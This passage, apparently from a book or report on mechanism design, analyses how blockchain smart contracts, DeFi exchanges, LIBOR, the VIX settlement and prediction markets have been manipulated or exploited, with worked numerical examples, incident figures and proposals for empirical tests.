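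The closest attempts specify in advance what participants want. In *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025) assume that everyone tries to maximise their cryptocurrency holdings, although the framework allows other goals. They use separate games to model an application, the network that carries its transactions, and the miners who order those transactions. They then combine the games and test whether anyone can earn more in the combined system than from the application alone.

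One of their cases is a contract that lets one party claim money before a deadline and gives it to the other party afterwards. Viewed alone, the contract is safe, because the first party simply claims in time. In the combined system, the second party can bribe miners to leave the claim out until the deadline has passed. Avarikioti and colleagues calculate how long the deadline must be. If 2 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power always takes the best fee on offer now and ignores bribes, a deadline of 144 blocks, about a day, is safe against bribes below 36 times the claim's fee. That calculation assumes that nobody involved earns anything outside the system from seeing the claim fail. (The same difficulty is sharper when a program can combine many contracts in a single blockchain transaction.)

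### What would settle the question

The theorems show that auctions that are truthful individually may not be truthful when several run at once. They also show that total value has a lower bound if there are no complements and bidders reach an equilibrium. It is unclear how often advertisers gain by misstating a target in a real market, and how far total value falls while the bidding software is still adjusting.

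Platforms could measure both by replaying their recorded auctions with their own software bidding for everyone. A platform would tighten one advertiser's target, let the bids adjust and record whether that advertiser gained, judged by its true target, then repeat this for thousands of advertisers under both first-price and second-price rules. An ordinary experiment, which changes the rules for a random half of users, would mislead the platform because the same advertisers' software would react to both halves at once. Li and Tang found that this biases the comparison in unpredictable ways.

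If few gained, and only a little, the failure of truthfulness would matter mainly to theorists. The platform should then give an AI agent the reports of several advertisers and let it split campaigns and choose targets jointly. Li and Tang constructed their chain reaction by hand. This test would show whether a capable agent could find such chains in a real market and cause them on purpose.

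## What happens when code is the only defence?

Most of the auctions described so far had some protection outside their rules. The FCC could demand a guaranty from DISH, and a complaint to the authorities ended the stamp dealers' ring. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds without a human operator, often has no such protection. Anyone can read the program, open any number of accounts without giving a name, and attack it for real money. Nobody can normally reverse a completed payment. Smart contracts therefore come close to an open test of how well mechanisms withstand attack.

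Most of the evidence comes from decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts do the work of exchanges and lenders. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 5,200 DeFi projects held more than 120 billion dollars in January 2026.

### An exchange that runs on one equation

An ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers. Many DeFi exchanges instead let people trade with a pool of two currencies, which depositors supply in return for a share of the trading fees. If the pool holds *x* of one currency and *y* of the other, the constant-product rule requires every trade, fees aside, to leave their product unchanged:

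$$x \cdot y = k.$$

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 200,000 dollars in a token that tracks the dollar. Then *k* is 20 million, and a very small purchase costs 2,000 dollars per ether. Zoe pays in 50,000 dollars. The pool now has 250,000 dollars and must keep 80 ether, so she receives 20, at an average price of 2,500 dollars. The next small buyer would pay 3,125. If ether still costs 2,000 elsewhere, other traders will sell ether to the pool until its price comes back down. Nobody therefore has to report a price to the contract.

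The rule guarantees only that a trader who buys from the pool and sells everything back, with nobody trading in between, gets exactly her money back, however she splits the trades, so she cannot profit from the pool alone. The guarantee doesn't cover other contracts that use the pool's price. A lending contract that looked up the price straight after Zoe's purchase would value ether at 3,125 dollars, and many thieves have distorted prices in this way to borrow too much against an overvalued asset.

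### A fortune for one transaction

A blockchain carries out a transaction completely or not at all, even when it involves a dozen contracts in sequence. This allows flash loans, which borrowers take out and repay within one transaction, without posting collateral. If the borrower doesn't repay by the end, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The Bank of Canada paper *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* describes the lender's default risk as zero and puts flash lending on Ethereum-compatible blockchains at over 2 trillion dollars in 2024. Traders use the loans, for example, to profit from price differences between exchanges. According to Bank Underground's *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), the only cost is the transaction fee, though some lenders also charge a small percentage.

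The same feature that protects the lender also protects an attacker. If his plan fails, the network cancels everything he did, and he loses only the fee. If the plan would earn *G*, the fee is *g* and the chance of success is *p*, he expects to profit whenever

$$p > \frac{g}{G+g}.$$

An anonymous attacker who pays a 100-dollar fee to try to steal a million dollars breaks even with a one in 10,000 chance of success. He can improve his chances by rehearsing on a private copy of the blockchain, with its real software and balances. In the earlier examples, enforcement relied on a penalty that made violations unprofitable, but this attacker expects almost no penalty.

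The first two flash-loan attacks came in February 2020. Hacking Distributed's *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes how researchers treated each attack as an optimisation problem and searched for better trade sizes. They found that one attacker, who made about 350,000 dollars, could have made 829,500 with the same method.

A network can rule out flash loans. A transaction on the XRP Ledger cannot contain calls from one contract to another, so nobody can borrow, distort a market and repay in a single transaction. BTC-ECHO's *XRP-Paukenschlag* points out that this restriction also excludes many legitimate uses. The restriction doesn't stop attackers who have enough money of their own.

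### Trading on both sides of a victim

Zoe's order usually waits in a public queue before it enters a block, and the block producer decides the sequence of the transactions it includes. Zoe can therefore lose money to somebody who sees her order before it executes. To limit her loss, she states the least she will accept, say 18 ether. Yusuf can get his own trades placed before and after hers.

- He buys 5.67 ether for about 12,000 dollars, which raises the price.
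- Zoe's 50,000 dollars now buy exactly 18 ether, so her order goes through.
- He sells his 5.67 ether at the higher price for about 18,100 dollars and gains about 6,100.

Traders call this a sandwich. Yusuf's gain depends only on Zoe's minimum, *m*. At the end he has no ether and she has *m*, so the pool holds 100 − *m* ether and therefore 20,000,000/(100 − *m*) dollars. The pool and Zoe started with 250,000 dollars between them, and Yusuf has the rest:

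$$\text{gain} = 250{,}000 - \frac{20{,}000{,}000}{100-m}.$$

If Zoe sets a minimum of 19.8 ether, he can gain at most about 620 dollars, which may not cover the pool fees. If she sets no minimum, he can take nearly all her money, provided he has enough capital of his own. He can't use a flash loan because the three trades are separate transactions. But a higher minimum also makes her order more likely to fail because of ordinary price movements.

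All three trades satisfy *x* · *y* = *k*. Yusuf profits because someone else trades between his purchase and his sale, and the pool's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Philip Daian and colleagues recorded trading bots bidding up transaction fees against one another to get their transactions processed first. They introduced the term "miner extractable value" for what a block producer can earn by choosing and ordering transactions, and warned that these profits could grow large enough to make it profitable for a producer to rewrite recent blocks.

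Thieves face the same risk. In January 2026 somebody prepared a flash-loan attack on the DeFi platform Makina, which lost about $5 million. According to Protos' *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M*, a bot appears to have acted before the attacker and taken $4 million of it.

### What the fee theorems cover

Until August 2021, Ethereum sold space in its blocks through what amounted to first-price auctions. Users now pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and may add a tip for the block producer. The network sets the base fee from how full the last block was. If *b* is the current fee, *g* the space used and *T* the target, which is half the maximum, the next fee is

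$$b' = b\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g-T}{T}\right).$$

A full block raises the fee by 12.5 per cent, and an empty one lowers it by the same proportion.

Tim Roughgarden analysed this design in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), before Ethereum adopted it. He proved that a producer concerned only with the current block does best by following the rules and cannot gain by inserting fake transactions. A user does best by truthfully stating the most she would pay, with a tip that just covers the producer's costs, unless the base fee is so low that the block cannot hold everyone willing to pay it. Chung and Shi's impossibility result relies on this case. Roughgarden also proved that producers and users cannot all gain by settling fees privately. This holds only because the base fee is destroyed, since a producer who received it could secretly refund part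 of it.

The fee auction seems to work roughly as intended. Yulin Liu and colleagues (2022) compared Ethereum before and after the change and found shorter waiting times and more similar prices within each block. They also found that profits from ordering transactions became a much larger share of producers' income, mainly because the network destroys the base fees. The proof depends on destroying those fees but does not cover profits from ordering.

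In Roughgarden's model, a producer earns only tips, and a user cares only about whether her transaction is included. Zoe's tip might be 2 dollars, while a producer who sandwiches her can gain 6,100 dollars. Fake transactions are unprofitable in the proof because they are worth nothing in themselves, but Yusuf's two trades are worth a lot.

Maryam Bahrani, Pranav Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023) later extended the model to producers who privately value some blocks more than others. They proved that no fee mechanism can be incentive compatible for both users and producers in this setting, except in trivial cases. They took this as a reason to add other components, such as competition among producers.

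Ethereum's producers had already begun to do something similar. Since 2022 most of them have used a separate auction to sell specialists the job of ordering transactions. The auction passes much of the profit to producers, but doesn't by itself return any to Zoe. She can send her order through a private channel that keeps it out of the public queue. Hu and Ruan (2026) point out in *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* that such channels may concentrate block building among a few participants.

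### Votes borrowed for one transaction

Some contracts let their users vote on changes to the rules. Beanstalk, a project that issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar, gave votes to people who deposited certain tokens. Under its emergency procedure, a proposal at least a day old could take effect at once if it won two thirds of the votes.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to Beanstalk that would give him the project's funds. A day later, in a single transaction, he borrowed about 1 billion dollars, deposited it to gain votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk's users lost about 182 million dollars, of which he kept about 76 million.

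If votes are proportional to deposits and everyone else holds *V*, an attacker who deposits *a* controls two thirds when

$$\frac{a}{a+V} \ge \frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{that is, when } a \ge 2V.$$

The rule depended on nobody putting in twice as much as all the other users together without a lasting interest in the project. With a flash loan, he needed the money only for the length of the transaction.

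This danger was already known. In October 2020 a firm had used a flash loan to help pass a vote at MakerDAO, a large DeFi lender. Other projects counted votes from balances recorded at an earlier time, a rule that would have given the borrowed deposits no votes.

### From price feeds to protocol logic

Tim Hall and Remo Stieger counted 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which took 1.211 billion dollars, about 18 per cent of all DeFi losses in that period. They divided the attacks into those that manipulate a price feed and those that abuse a protocol's own logic. Logic exploits caused 28 per cent of the flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55 per cent after that. Their peer-reviewed study appeared in the *Journal of Financial Crime*, and these figures come from Chowdhary's (2026) summary of it, *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol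 logic exploits*.

The largest logic exploit hit the lender Euler in March 2023 and cost it about 195 million dollars. *Penetrating the Hostile* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, which are easier to follow with small, made-up numbers.

- The attacker borrows 100 in a flash loan and deposits it. He then uses a function that creates matching claims and debts, and ends with 1,100 in deposit claims against 1,000 in debt.
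- He donates 300 of his claims to Euler's reserves. Euler failed to check that a donor could still cover his debts, so he is left with claims of 800 against a debt of 1,000.
- Euler lets anybody take over an insolvent account's claims at a discount. From a second account, he takes the 800 and only 640 of the debt.
- The second account is worth 160. He withdraws that, repays the 100 and keeps 60.

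Nobody will ever pay the first account's remaining debt of 360. Euler's reserves gained 300, so its depositors are 60 short.

The reported shift depends heavily on this theft and one other. Chowdhary mentions a governance attack costing 181 million dollars, almost certainly Beanstalk, and gives 197 million as the largest attack, which fits Euler. Both fall in the later period. Removing them would cut the share of logic exploits from 55 to about 35 per cent if all 1.211 billion dollars had been lost in that period. Some of the money was lost earlier, so the true figure is lower, possibly below the original 28 per cent. The study shows that logic exploits can be extremely costly, but it is weak evidence that most attackers changed their methods.

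A defence aimed at price feeds would miss flash loan attacks that don't manipulate prices. In *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks*, Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025) present a system that detects such attacks in about 150 milliseconds and then disrupts them. They estimate that it could have saved more than 405 million dollars in past attacks, but those attackers had no reason to disguise their transactions from it.

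### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Flash loans account for only a small part of recent losses. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) counts 218 incidents over four years, with losses of about 7.76 billion dollars. Stolen private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, caused 24.4 per cent of the total. The dominant theft of 2025 was at the exchange Bybit, where attackers took 1.44 billion dollars by deceiving the people who approved transfers. The largest DeFi loss that year was 223 million dollars at Cetus, caused by an arithmetic error in the code.

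*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) records 135 DeFi incidents in the first half of 2026, with losses of 939.86 million. The researchers found earlier public security audits for 68 of the projects, but in 46 of those cases the attack exploited something the auditors had not been asked to examine. These 46 cases accounted for 94 per cent of the audited projects' losses, or 72 per cent without the two largest. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, a security company, but the pattern fits the sceptics' complaint that people treat a limited check as if it covered the whole system.

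In late October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Reuters' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) quotes the company as saying the attack involved a compromised laptop. Frances's *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* puts losses for the year to the end of October at $8.74 billion. Without Binance they were $2.38 billion, slightly less than in the same months of 2025, although the number of incidents had risen from 120 to 325. Another tracker puts the 2026 total at $9.2 billion. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) attributes the difficulty of combining such reports to inconsistent terminology.

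The table sorts the main causes by whether an incentive theorem could have ruled them out if its game form had included flash loans and free accounts.

| Cause | Example | Could an incentive theorem have excluded it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or misused keys | Chainflip, 2026 | No |
| Deceived staff or infected computers | Bybit, 2025; Binance, 2026 | No |
| Faults in outside suppliers' software | Bitget, 2026 | No |
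| Coding errors | Cetus, 2025; Symbiosis, 2026 | No |
| Manipulated prices | Makina, 2026 | Partly, if it covers the cost of moving the price |
| Gaps in a protocol's logic | Euler, 2023 | Yes, if it covers every function |
| Borrowed votes | Beanstalk, 2022 | Yes |

The Chainflip thief apparently had a valid signature from the protocol's own key. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker turns 25 cents into 46 billion fake Bitcoins to steal $770,000* explains that the Symbiosis thief gained an administrator's powers and set a negative transaction fee, which the code failed to reject. Neither loss had anything to do with honest users' incentives under the rules.

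So a theorem might have ruled out two of the seven causes and part of a third, which together account for a small share of the money lost. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) collects 276 attacks that manipulated the economic quantities a contract relies on, excluding well-known coding flaws. They cost about 524 million dollars between October 2020 and March 2026. That is less than 7 per cent of the 7.76 billion in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, although the two lists cover different years and incidents. Hall and Stieger's 18 per cent is higher partly because it includes reentrancy, a coding flaw in which an attacker calls a contract again before it has updated its records.

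The share is larger by number of incidents, perhaps a third, since the 276 attacks came mainly from a list of 754. The counts leave out ordinary sandwich trades, because nobody reports a poor price as a theft. They therefore understate the failures that an incentive theorem is meant to address.

### How far the evidence carries to other markets

Several features of public blockchains make attacks easier than elsewhere. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* notes that banks can block suspicious transfers, whereas nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. Developers also copy one another's code, including its flaws. Cao and colleagues describe a July 2023 attack on one project that worked seven hours later on another with the same function. By contrast, a company that bids in a spectrum auction is identifiable, and it can lose its licence or be fined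 by a regulator.

Even on blockchains, people sometimes intervene after a theft. When 120 million dollars was stolen from the lender Tectonic, the operators of its network erased 114 minutes of transactions, which reversed about 111 million of the losses, according to iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses*. After the Binance theft, companies that issue dollar tokens froze more than 2.3 billion dollars. But the thief at Chainflip finished within ten minutes, before the issuers could act, according to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026).

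Other markets may also look safer than they are. A theft from a smart contract is visible to everyone within minutes, while the stamp dealers' ring ran for at least 15 years before outsiders learned of it. Blockchain losses probably overstate how easily an attacker can empty an ordinary market in one night, and they provide little evidence about slow, concealed losses.

### What would settle the question

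Researchers could first agree on a common way to record thefts. For each theft, they would note whether the software did what its designers intended, and whether a player with borrowed money and several accounts could have profited by following the rules. They would also need to record similar contracts that survived, because a list of thefts alone cannot show whether projects with an incentive analysis fail less often.

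An exchange could directly measure the cost of sandwich trades by randomly assigning half its pools to process trades one after another and the rest to settle all the trades in a block at one price, so that their order no longer mattered. Comparing what traders received in each group with prices elsewhere would show how much the single-price rule saved them while real attackers tried to defeat it.

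A regulated market could test how much of the danger comes from the setting by running the same contracts with identified users and payments that officials can reverse within a day. It would have to reward outsiders for breaking in, because otherwise a year without a break-in might mean only that nobody had tried.

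## Can the prices a mechanism relies on be trusted?

Thieves can distort a pool's price and then borrow against it. Ordinary markets have the same weakness wherever a payment depends on a number calculated somewhere else. For instance, the second-price theorem took the published exchange rate for Ben's foreign bid as given and put no limit on how far he could move it.

### When moving a price pays

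In the cash-settled markets that Zhang (2019) studies, traders hold contracts that pay out according to a benchmark, and the benchmark comes from trades in some other market. Let *R* be what a trader's contracts gain for each dollar the benchmark rises, Δ the size of the move, and *C* the cost of causing it. Manipulation pays when

$$R \cdot \Delta > C(\Delta).$$

Suppose Xenia holds contracts that pay her the official closing price of a metal on 100,000 tonnes. The closing price is the volume-weighted average of trades in the last few minutes of the day, when 9,000 tonnes usually change hands at about 100 dollars. Xenia buys another 1,000 tonnes at 110. The closing price becomes

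$$\frac{9{,}000 \times 100 + 1{,}000 \times 110}{10{,}000} = 101.$$

She has overpaid by 10,000 dollars for the metal, but her contracts pay 100,000 dollars more, so she clears 90,000.

Whether this pays does not depend on how much she buys or how far she overpays. If she buys *s* tonnes at *z* above the true price, she loses *sz*. If the total volume in the window is *V*, she raises the average by *sz*/*V* and gains *Rsz*/*V* on her contracts. She therefore profits exactly when *R* is greater than *V*, that is, when her contracts cover more metal than everyone trades in the window. With contracts on only 8,000 tonnes, the same purchase would have left her 2,000 down. (If her high price attracts more sellers, *V* rises and she needs a larger position. An expected fine adds to her costs.)

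### LIBOR, a benchmark without trades

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. At one time an estimated 400 trillion dollars of contracts referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). Each day a panel of banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow just before 11 in the morning. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Duffie and Dworczak (2014) point out in *Robust Benchmark Design* that the loans were hypothetical, so no bank had to have borrowed anything. A bank could therefore move LIBOR by submitting a different number, without having to overpay for anything as Xenia did for metal.

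Many banks on the panel also held swaps, contracts whose payments depended on LIBOR. In December 2006 a trader in New York told the employee who submitted his bank's rate that he "would like setting to be as low as possible". Investigators found that such requests had gone on for years. During the financial crisis, banks also understated their rates to look healthier than they were.

Dropping extreme answers gave limited protection. Suppose eight banks answer 3.00, 3.01 and so on up to 3.07 per cent, and the administrator drops the two highest and two lowest. The middle four average 3.035. If the bank that answered 3.05 says 3.01 instead, the average falls to 3.025. On $10 billion of swaps that pay three months' interest at this rate, the difference is worth $250,000. An answer of 2.50 would have had the same effect, so trimming limits the effect of an absurd answer but does not stop a plausible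 false one from moving the average.

By February 2017 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had fined dealers 5.29 billion dollars for manipulating LIBOR, its euro counterpart Euribor, currency benchmarks and ISDAFIX, a benchmark for swaps. Dealers had to honour the quotes used to set ISDAFIX, so distorting it cost them money, but some did it anyway. Duffie and Dworczak recount that a broker asked how much "ammo" certain Deutsche Bank traders had for moving the rate at 11 o'clock, which presumably meant how much they were prepared to lose.

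International regulators recommended in 2013 that benchmarks rest on actual transactions or on quotes that others could accept. Duffie and Stein, in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial-Market Benchmarks*, proposed counting more types of loan towards LIBOR and moving much of the derivatives trade to other rates. But too few loans were being made, and in 2017 Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, noted that LIBOR had no active underlying market. The last LIBOR rates appeared on 30 September 2024. Their main replacements, SONIA for sterling and SOFR for dollars, come from large numbers of actual overnight loans. International regulators still warn against successors that include banks' credit risk, as LIBOR did, because they do not consider such rates robust enough for wide use.

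In 2015 a jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, of conspiring to manipulate LIBOR. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction and that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over Euribor. The court's summary, *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), explains that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion and that a bank could often choose among several defensible figures.

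Hayes admitted asking for figures in that range that suited his trades, but denied asking anyone to submit a rate they did not believe. His trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission made with any thought of commercial advantage could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided whether the submitters genuinely held the opinions they gave. It added that a properly directed jury would have had "ample evidence" to convict.

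The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025, since updated) states that the office did not seek a retrial. On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned five more convictions. Two days later, despite the prosecutors' opposition, it overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty. One of the nine convictions remains. AP's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* also reports 11 acquittals.

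The numerical example shows why the definition was hard to enforce. If the bank could honestly defend any figure from 3.01 to 3.05, submitting 3.01 moved the benchmark as far as any lie could. Fines and prison sentences can deter false answers only if a court can tell them from true ones, and LIBOR's question often had several true answers.

### The monthly settlement of the VIX

Benchmarks built on real trades can also be vulnerable if some of the trades are in thin markets. The VIX measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 share index to fluctuate over the next 30 days. Cboe, a Chicago exchange, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500. Futures and options on the VIX settle once a month at a value also calculated from S&P 500 option prices.

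The calculation uses only out-of-the-money options, which would pay nothing at the current level of the index, such as the right to sell the index at 1,000 when it stands at 2,000. Options like this one trade little, but they have a large influence because the formula weights each option's price by the gap between neighbouring exercise prices, divided by the square of the option's own exercise price. With equal gaps, a one-dollar change in the price of an option at 1,000 counts four times as much as the same change at 2,000.

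Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that at the moment of VIX settlement, trading volume in S&P options jumped only in the out-of-the-money options used to calculate the index. It jumped more in options with a larger influence on the VIX, including where that influence changes abruptly from one option to the next. They also tested two innocent explanations, that traders were hedging and that they had gathered at one time to find people to trade with. Differences between calls and puts, the number of contracts outstanding, and a similar European contract that settles by another method all counted against both.

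Newswise quotes Shams as saying that the VIX jumps by 31 basis points on average by their most conservative measure. If that means 0.31 of an index point, the jump is worth $3.1 million to someone holding 10,000 VIX futures, which each pay $1,000 per point.

Cboe's chairman and president replied in an open letter in April 2018 (CAIA 2018). BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports that the exchange vehemently denied the claim and said the patterns had explanations that "require no illicit motive". A trader whose VIX contracts are expiring may want to keep the same exposure, and the natural way to do that is to buy those options in roughly those proportions. The European comparison weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a different settlement method would also change how hedgers trade. We cannot tell from volumes alone whether the option buyers also held enough VIX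 contracts to make manipulation profitable.

### How to weight the trades

Duffie and Dworczak ask how an administrator should combine trades into a benchmark when some of the traders profit from moving it. Their administrator sees the price and size of each trade and chooses a weight *f*(*s*) for a trade of size *s*. A trader who gains *R* for each dollar on the benchmark will manipulate if there is any size for which

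$$R\,f(s) > \gamma s,$$

where γ is the loss on each unit she trades for each dollar of distortion. In Xenia's case γ is 1.

Giving every trade the same weight would make the best benchmark if everyone traded honestly and all prices were equally accurate, but it lets a tiny trade move the benchmark as far as a large one at almost no cost. Oil traders reportedly exploited this in a published price by offering to sell a small amount at a loss, then buying shiploads at the reduced price. Weighting trades by volume makes each unit of influence on the benchmark cost the same whatever the trade's size, which is why Xenia needed a position larger than the market.

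Weighting by volume also has a drawback, because anyone who still finds manipulation worthwhile makes the largest trade allowed and so gets the largest weight, while small honest trades hardly count. Duffie and Dworczak therefore find that the weight should rise with trade size and then level off. A simple version is to weight by volume up to a cap.

In one of their numerical examples, ten traders have trades of random size and random positions in the benchmark. In the table below, the rows for equal weights follow from their formulas, and the other rows are their own results.

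| Weight on each trade | Chance that a trader manipulates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, if everyone were honest | 0% | 0.100 |
| Equal | 100% | 0.200 |
| By volume | 7% | 0.190 |
| By volume up to a cap | 24% | 0.149 |
| Best possible | 28% | 0.142 |

Weighting by volume prevents most manipulation here, but its error is a third higher than the lowest possible, and barely lower than the error when weights are equal and every trader manipulates. The cap recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, although more than three times as many traders manipulate as under volume weighting. Deterring all manipulation isn't the best target, even when the administrator can achieve it. In another of the paper's examples, the benchmark that deters all manipulation has an error of about 0.167, while one that leaves a fifth of traders manipulating has an error of 0.160.

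These results assume that traders act separately and are as likely to push the price up as down, so their distortions partly cancel. With one dominant trader like Xenia, the distortions would not cancel, and the 7 per cent would matter more.

A cap also requires the administrator to know who is trading. If every trade above 50 tonnes counts as 50, a trader can split 100 tonnes into two trades and double her weight. Duffie and Dworczak prove that when the administrator can't detect or prevent such splitting, the best choice is plain volume weighting. Anonymous markets have this problem because anyone can open a second account.

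### What it costs to move an oracle

An oracle is a service or formula that supplies a smart contract with a price or other outside fact. The cheapest kind to build reads the current price of one exchange pool, and it is also the cheapest to manipulate. The earlier pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollars prices ether at 2,000 dollars. To double that price, a trader pays in about 82,800 dollars, which she can borrow through a flash loan, and takes out 29.3 ether. If she sells the ether back within the same transaction, nobody can trade in between, and with a fee of 0.3 per cent on each trade she loses only about 500 dollars.

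The contract could instead use the pool's average price over the past 30 minutes, or 150 blocks on Ethereum. To affect the average, the attacker must leave the price distorted from one block to the next, which gives other traders a chance to sell ether to the pool before she can. Her 29.3 ether are worth about 58,600 dollars elsewhere, so each block at double the price costs her about 24,300. Keeping this up for all 150 blocks would cost 3.6 million. She can do it more cheaply by raising the price 151-fold for a single block, which doubles the average at a cost of about 2.1 million. (Some newer pools average the logarithm of the price, which rules out that shortcut.)

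A flash loan can't help the attacker here. But if she produces two blocks in a row, she can distort the price at the end of the first and reverse it at the start of the second before anyone else trades. She then loses only about $13,500 in fees.

The average also lags behind real price changes. If ether falls to 1,000, the contract still values it at 1,500 fifteen minutes later and will lend too much against it.

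A committee of reporters can draw prices from many markets. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes two such services. Chainlink's nodes collect prices from outside the blockchain and post an agreed price when the price has moved by more than a set amount or a set time has passed. Pyth's users fetch a signed price when they need one, and updates can take as little as 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

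Suppose a contract takes the median of 21 reports. An attacker who controls ten reporters can move the median no further than the highest or lowest honest report. To move it beyond that range, she has to corrupt an eleventh. If the contract used a plain average, one false report could move the result as far as she liked. She can also move the price on the exchanges the reporters read, without corrupting any of them. That is very expensive for ether but may be cheap for a token that trades on a few thin markets, as in the 2022 attack on Mango Markets, which led to a prosecution.

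How safe a design needs to be depends on how much money relies on it. If a thief could take a million dollars from a lending contract by doubling a price, they would spend 500 dollars to do it, but not 2.1 million. Designers can also combine methods. Xiong and colleagues add price averaging and a mechanism that halts the contract when prices move too far, and report that this cut the price distortion in simulated attacks from 56 per cent to under 5 per cent. Real attackers would know about the halt and might trigger it on purpose.

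### When the price is right and the collateral is wrong

An attack on the lender Kava Lend, formerly HARD, succeeded in November 2026 without moving any outside price. The Block's *Kava Lend loses roughly $3.8 million to hack* (2026) reconstructs the attack from blockchain records and Kava's public code. The thief used the nearly abandoned market for BUSD, a dollar token whose issuer had stopped making new ones in 2023.

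- Kava Lend credits depositors by dividing the interest that borrowers pay by the market's net supply. With a net supply of 10,000 dollars and interest of 1 dollar, each deposit grows by 0.01 per cent.
- The code skips the division if the net supply is exactly zero, but not if it is merely tiny. The thief used a small loan to cut it to two hundred-millionths of a dollar. At that level, a thousandth of a cent in interest multiplies every deposit about 500 times.
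- Within three minutes, deposits had grown roughly 243,000-fold. The thief's own BUSD, which must have been worth about 5,000 dollars, now counted as 1.25 billion.
- He borrowed KAVA, the network's own currency, 127 times. A second account cleared each loan, which got around a cap on borrowing.

The pool fell from 55.33 million KAVA to 0.19 in just over an hour and a half. The stolen coins were worth $3.76 million at the price before the attack. The thief moved 49.2 million KAVA to another network and received only about $2.09 million for them, selling most within an hour. Kava had not published its own account when The Block reported these figures.

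A perfect oracle would have reported throughout that one BUSD was worth one dollar, but the contract multiplied that price by a false quantity. The Duffie–Dworczak theory doesn't apply here because the thief never had to trade at a bad price.

A theft in April 2026 shows another way collateral can be worthless even when its reported price is correct. The thieves stole tokens from the DeFi project KelpDAO and borrowed ether against them, leaving the lenders Aave and Compound with an estimated 246 million dollars in bad debt. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* reports Aave's finding that its contracts and oracles had worked as designed.

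An attack that fails the profit condition can still do damage. In March 2026 an attacker got around the lender Venus's limit on collateral in a token called THE, built up a position 3.67 times that limit and borrowed about $14.9 million. BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026) finds from blockchain records that both Venus and the attacker lost money. The attacker may have miscalculated or earned money elsewhere that these records don't show, for example by betting against the token on another exchange.

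Pricing errors can cause losses without an attacker, and safeguards on prices can themselves introduce such errors. Aave limits how fast the recorded value of some tokens can rise, to prevent loans against value that isn't there, according to a comment on its *Post-Mortem*. In March 2026 two settings in that safeguard did not match, and Aave priced one token about 2.85 per cent too low. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) reports forced sales of about 26 million dollars of borrowers' positions. A month earlier the lender Moonwell had lost 1.78 million dollars after a coding error made its oracle drastically undervalue a token. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write the code, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026).

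### Paying out on an event

Prediction markets pay out according to whether an event happened, so somebody has to decide whether it did. Polymarket, one of the largest, sends many disputed questions to a vote among holders of a token called UMA. In March 2025 it paid out as if Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. One token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. The question, like LIBOR's, was open to interpretation, and some of the voters may have bet on the answer.

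The profit condition applies here too. Suppose a trader stands to win 7 million dollars if the vote goes his way, and he needs to buy 10 million dollars' worth of voting tokens to be sure of it. He can sell the tokens afterwards, so his cost is only the fall in their price. If a plainly wrong result makes them fall by 20 per cent, he loses 2 million dollars and still makes a profit of 5 million. The vote protects the market only if the tokens would lose most of their value, or if the rules confiscate the tokens of people who vote dishonestly, which again requires somebody to know the true answer.

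### What would settle the question

For ordinary benchmarks, regulators could collect each account's position in the contracts and its trades in the settlement window, data that researchers lack. If manipulation explains the VIX pattern, the jumps should be larger in months when some trader's position is large relative to the volume of the options, and those traders should be the ones buying. If hedging explains it, the buyers should mostly be people replacing contracts that are about to expire. An exchange could also settle contracts in randomly chosen months on an average over a longer period and see whether the jumps shrink.

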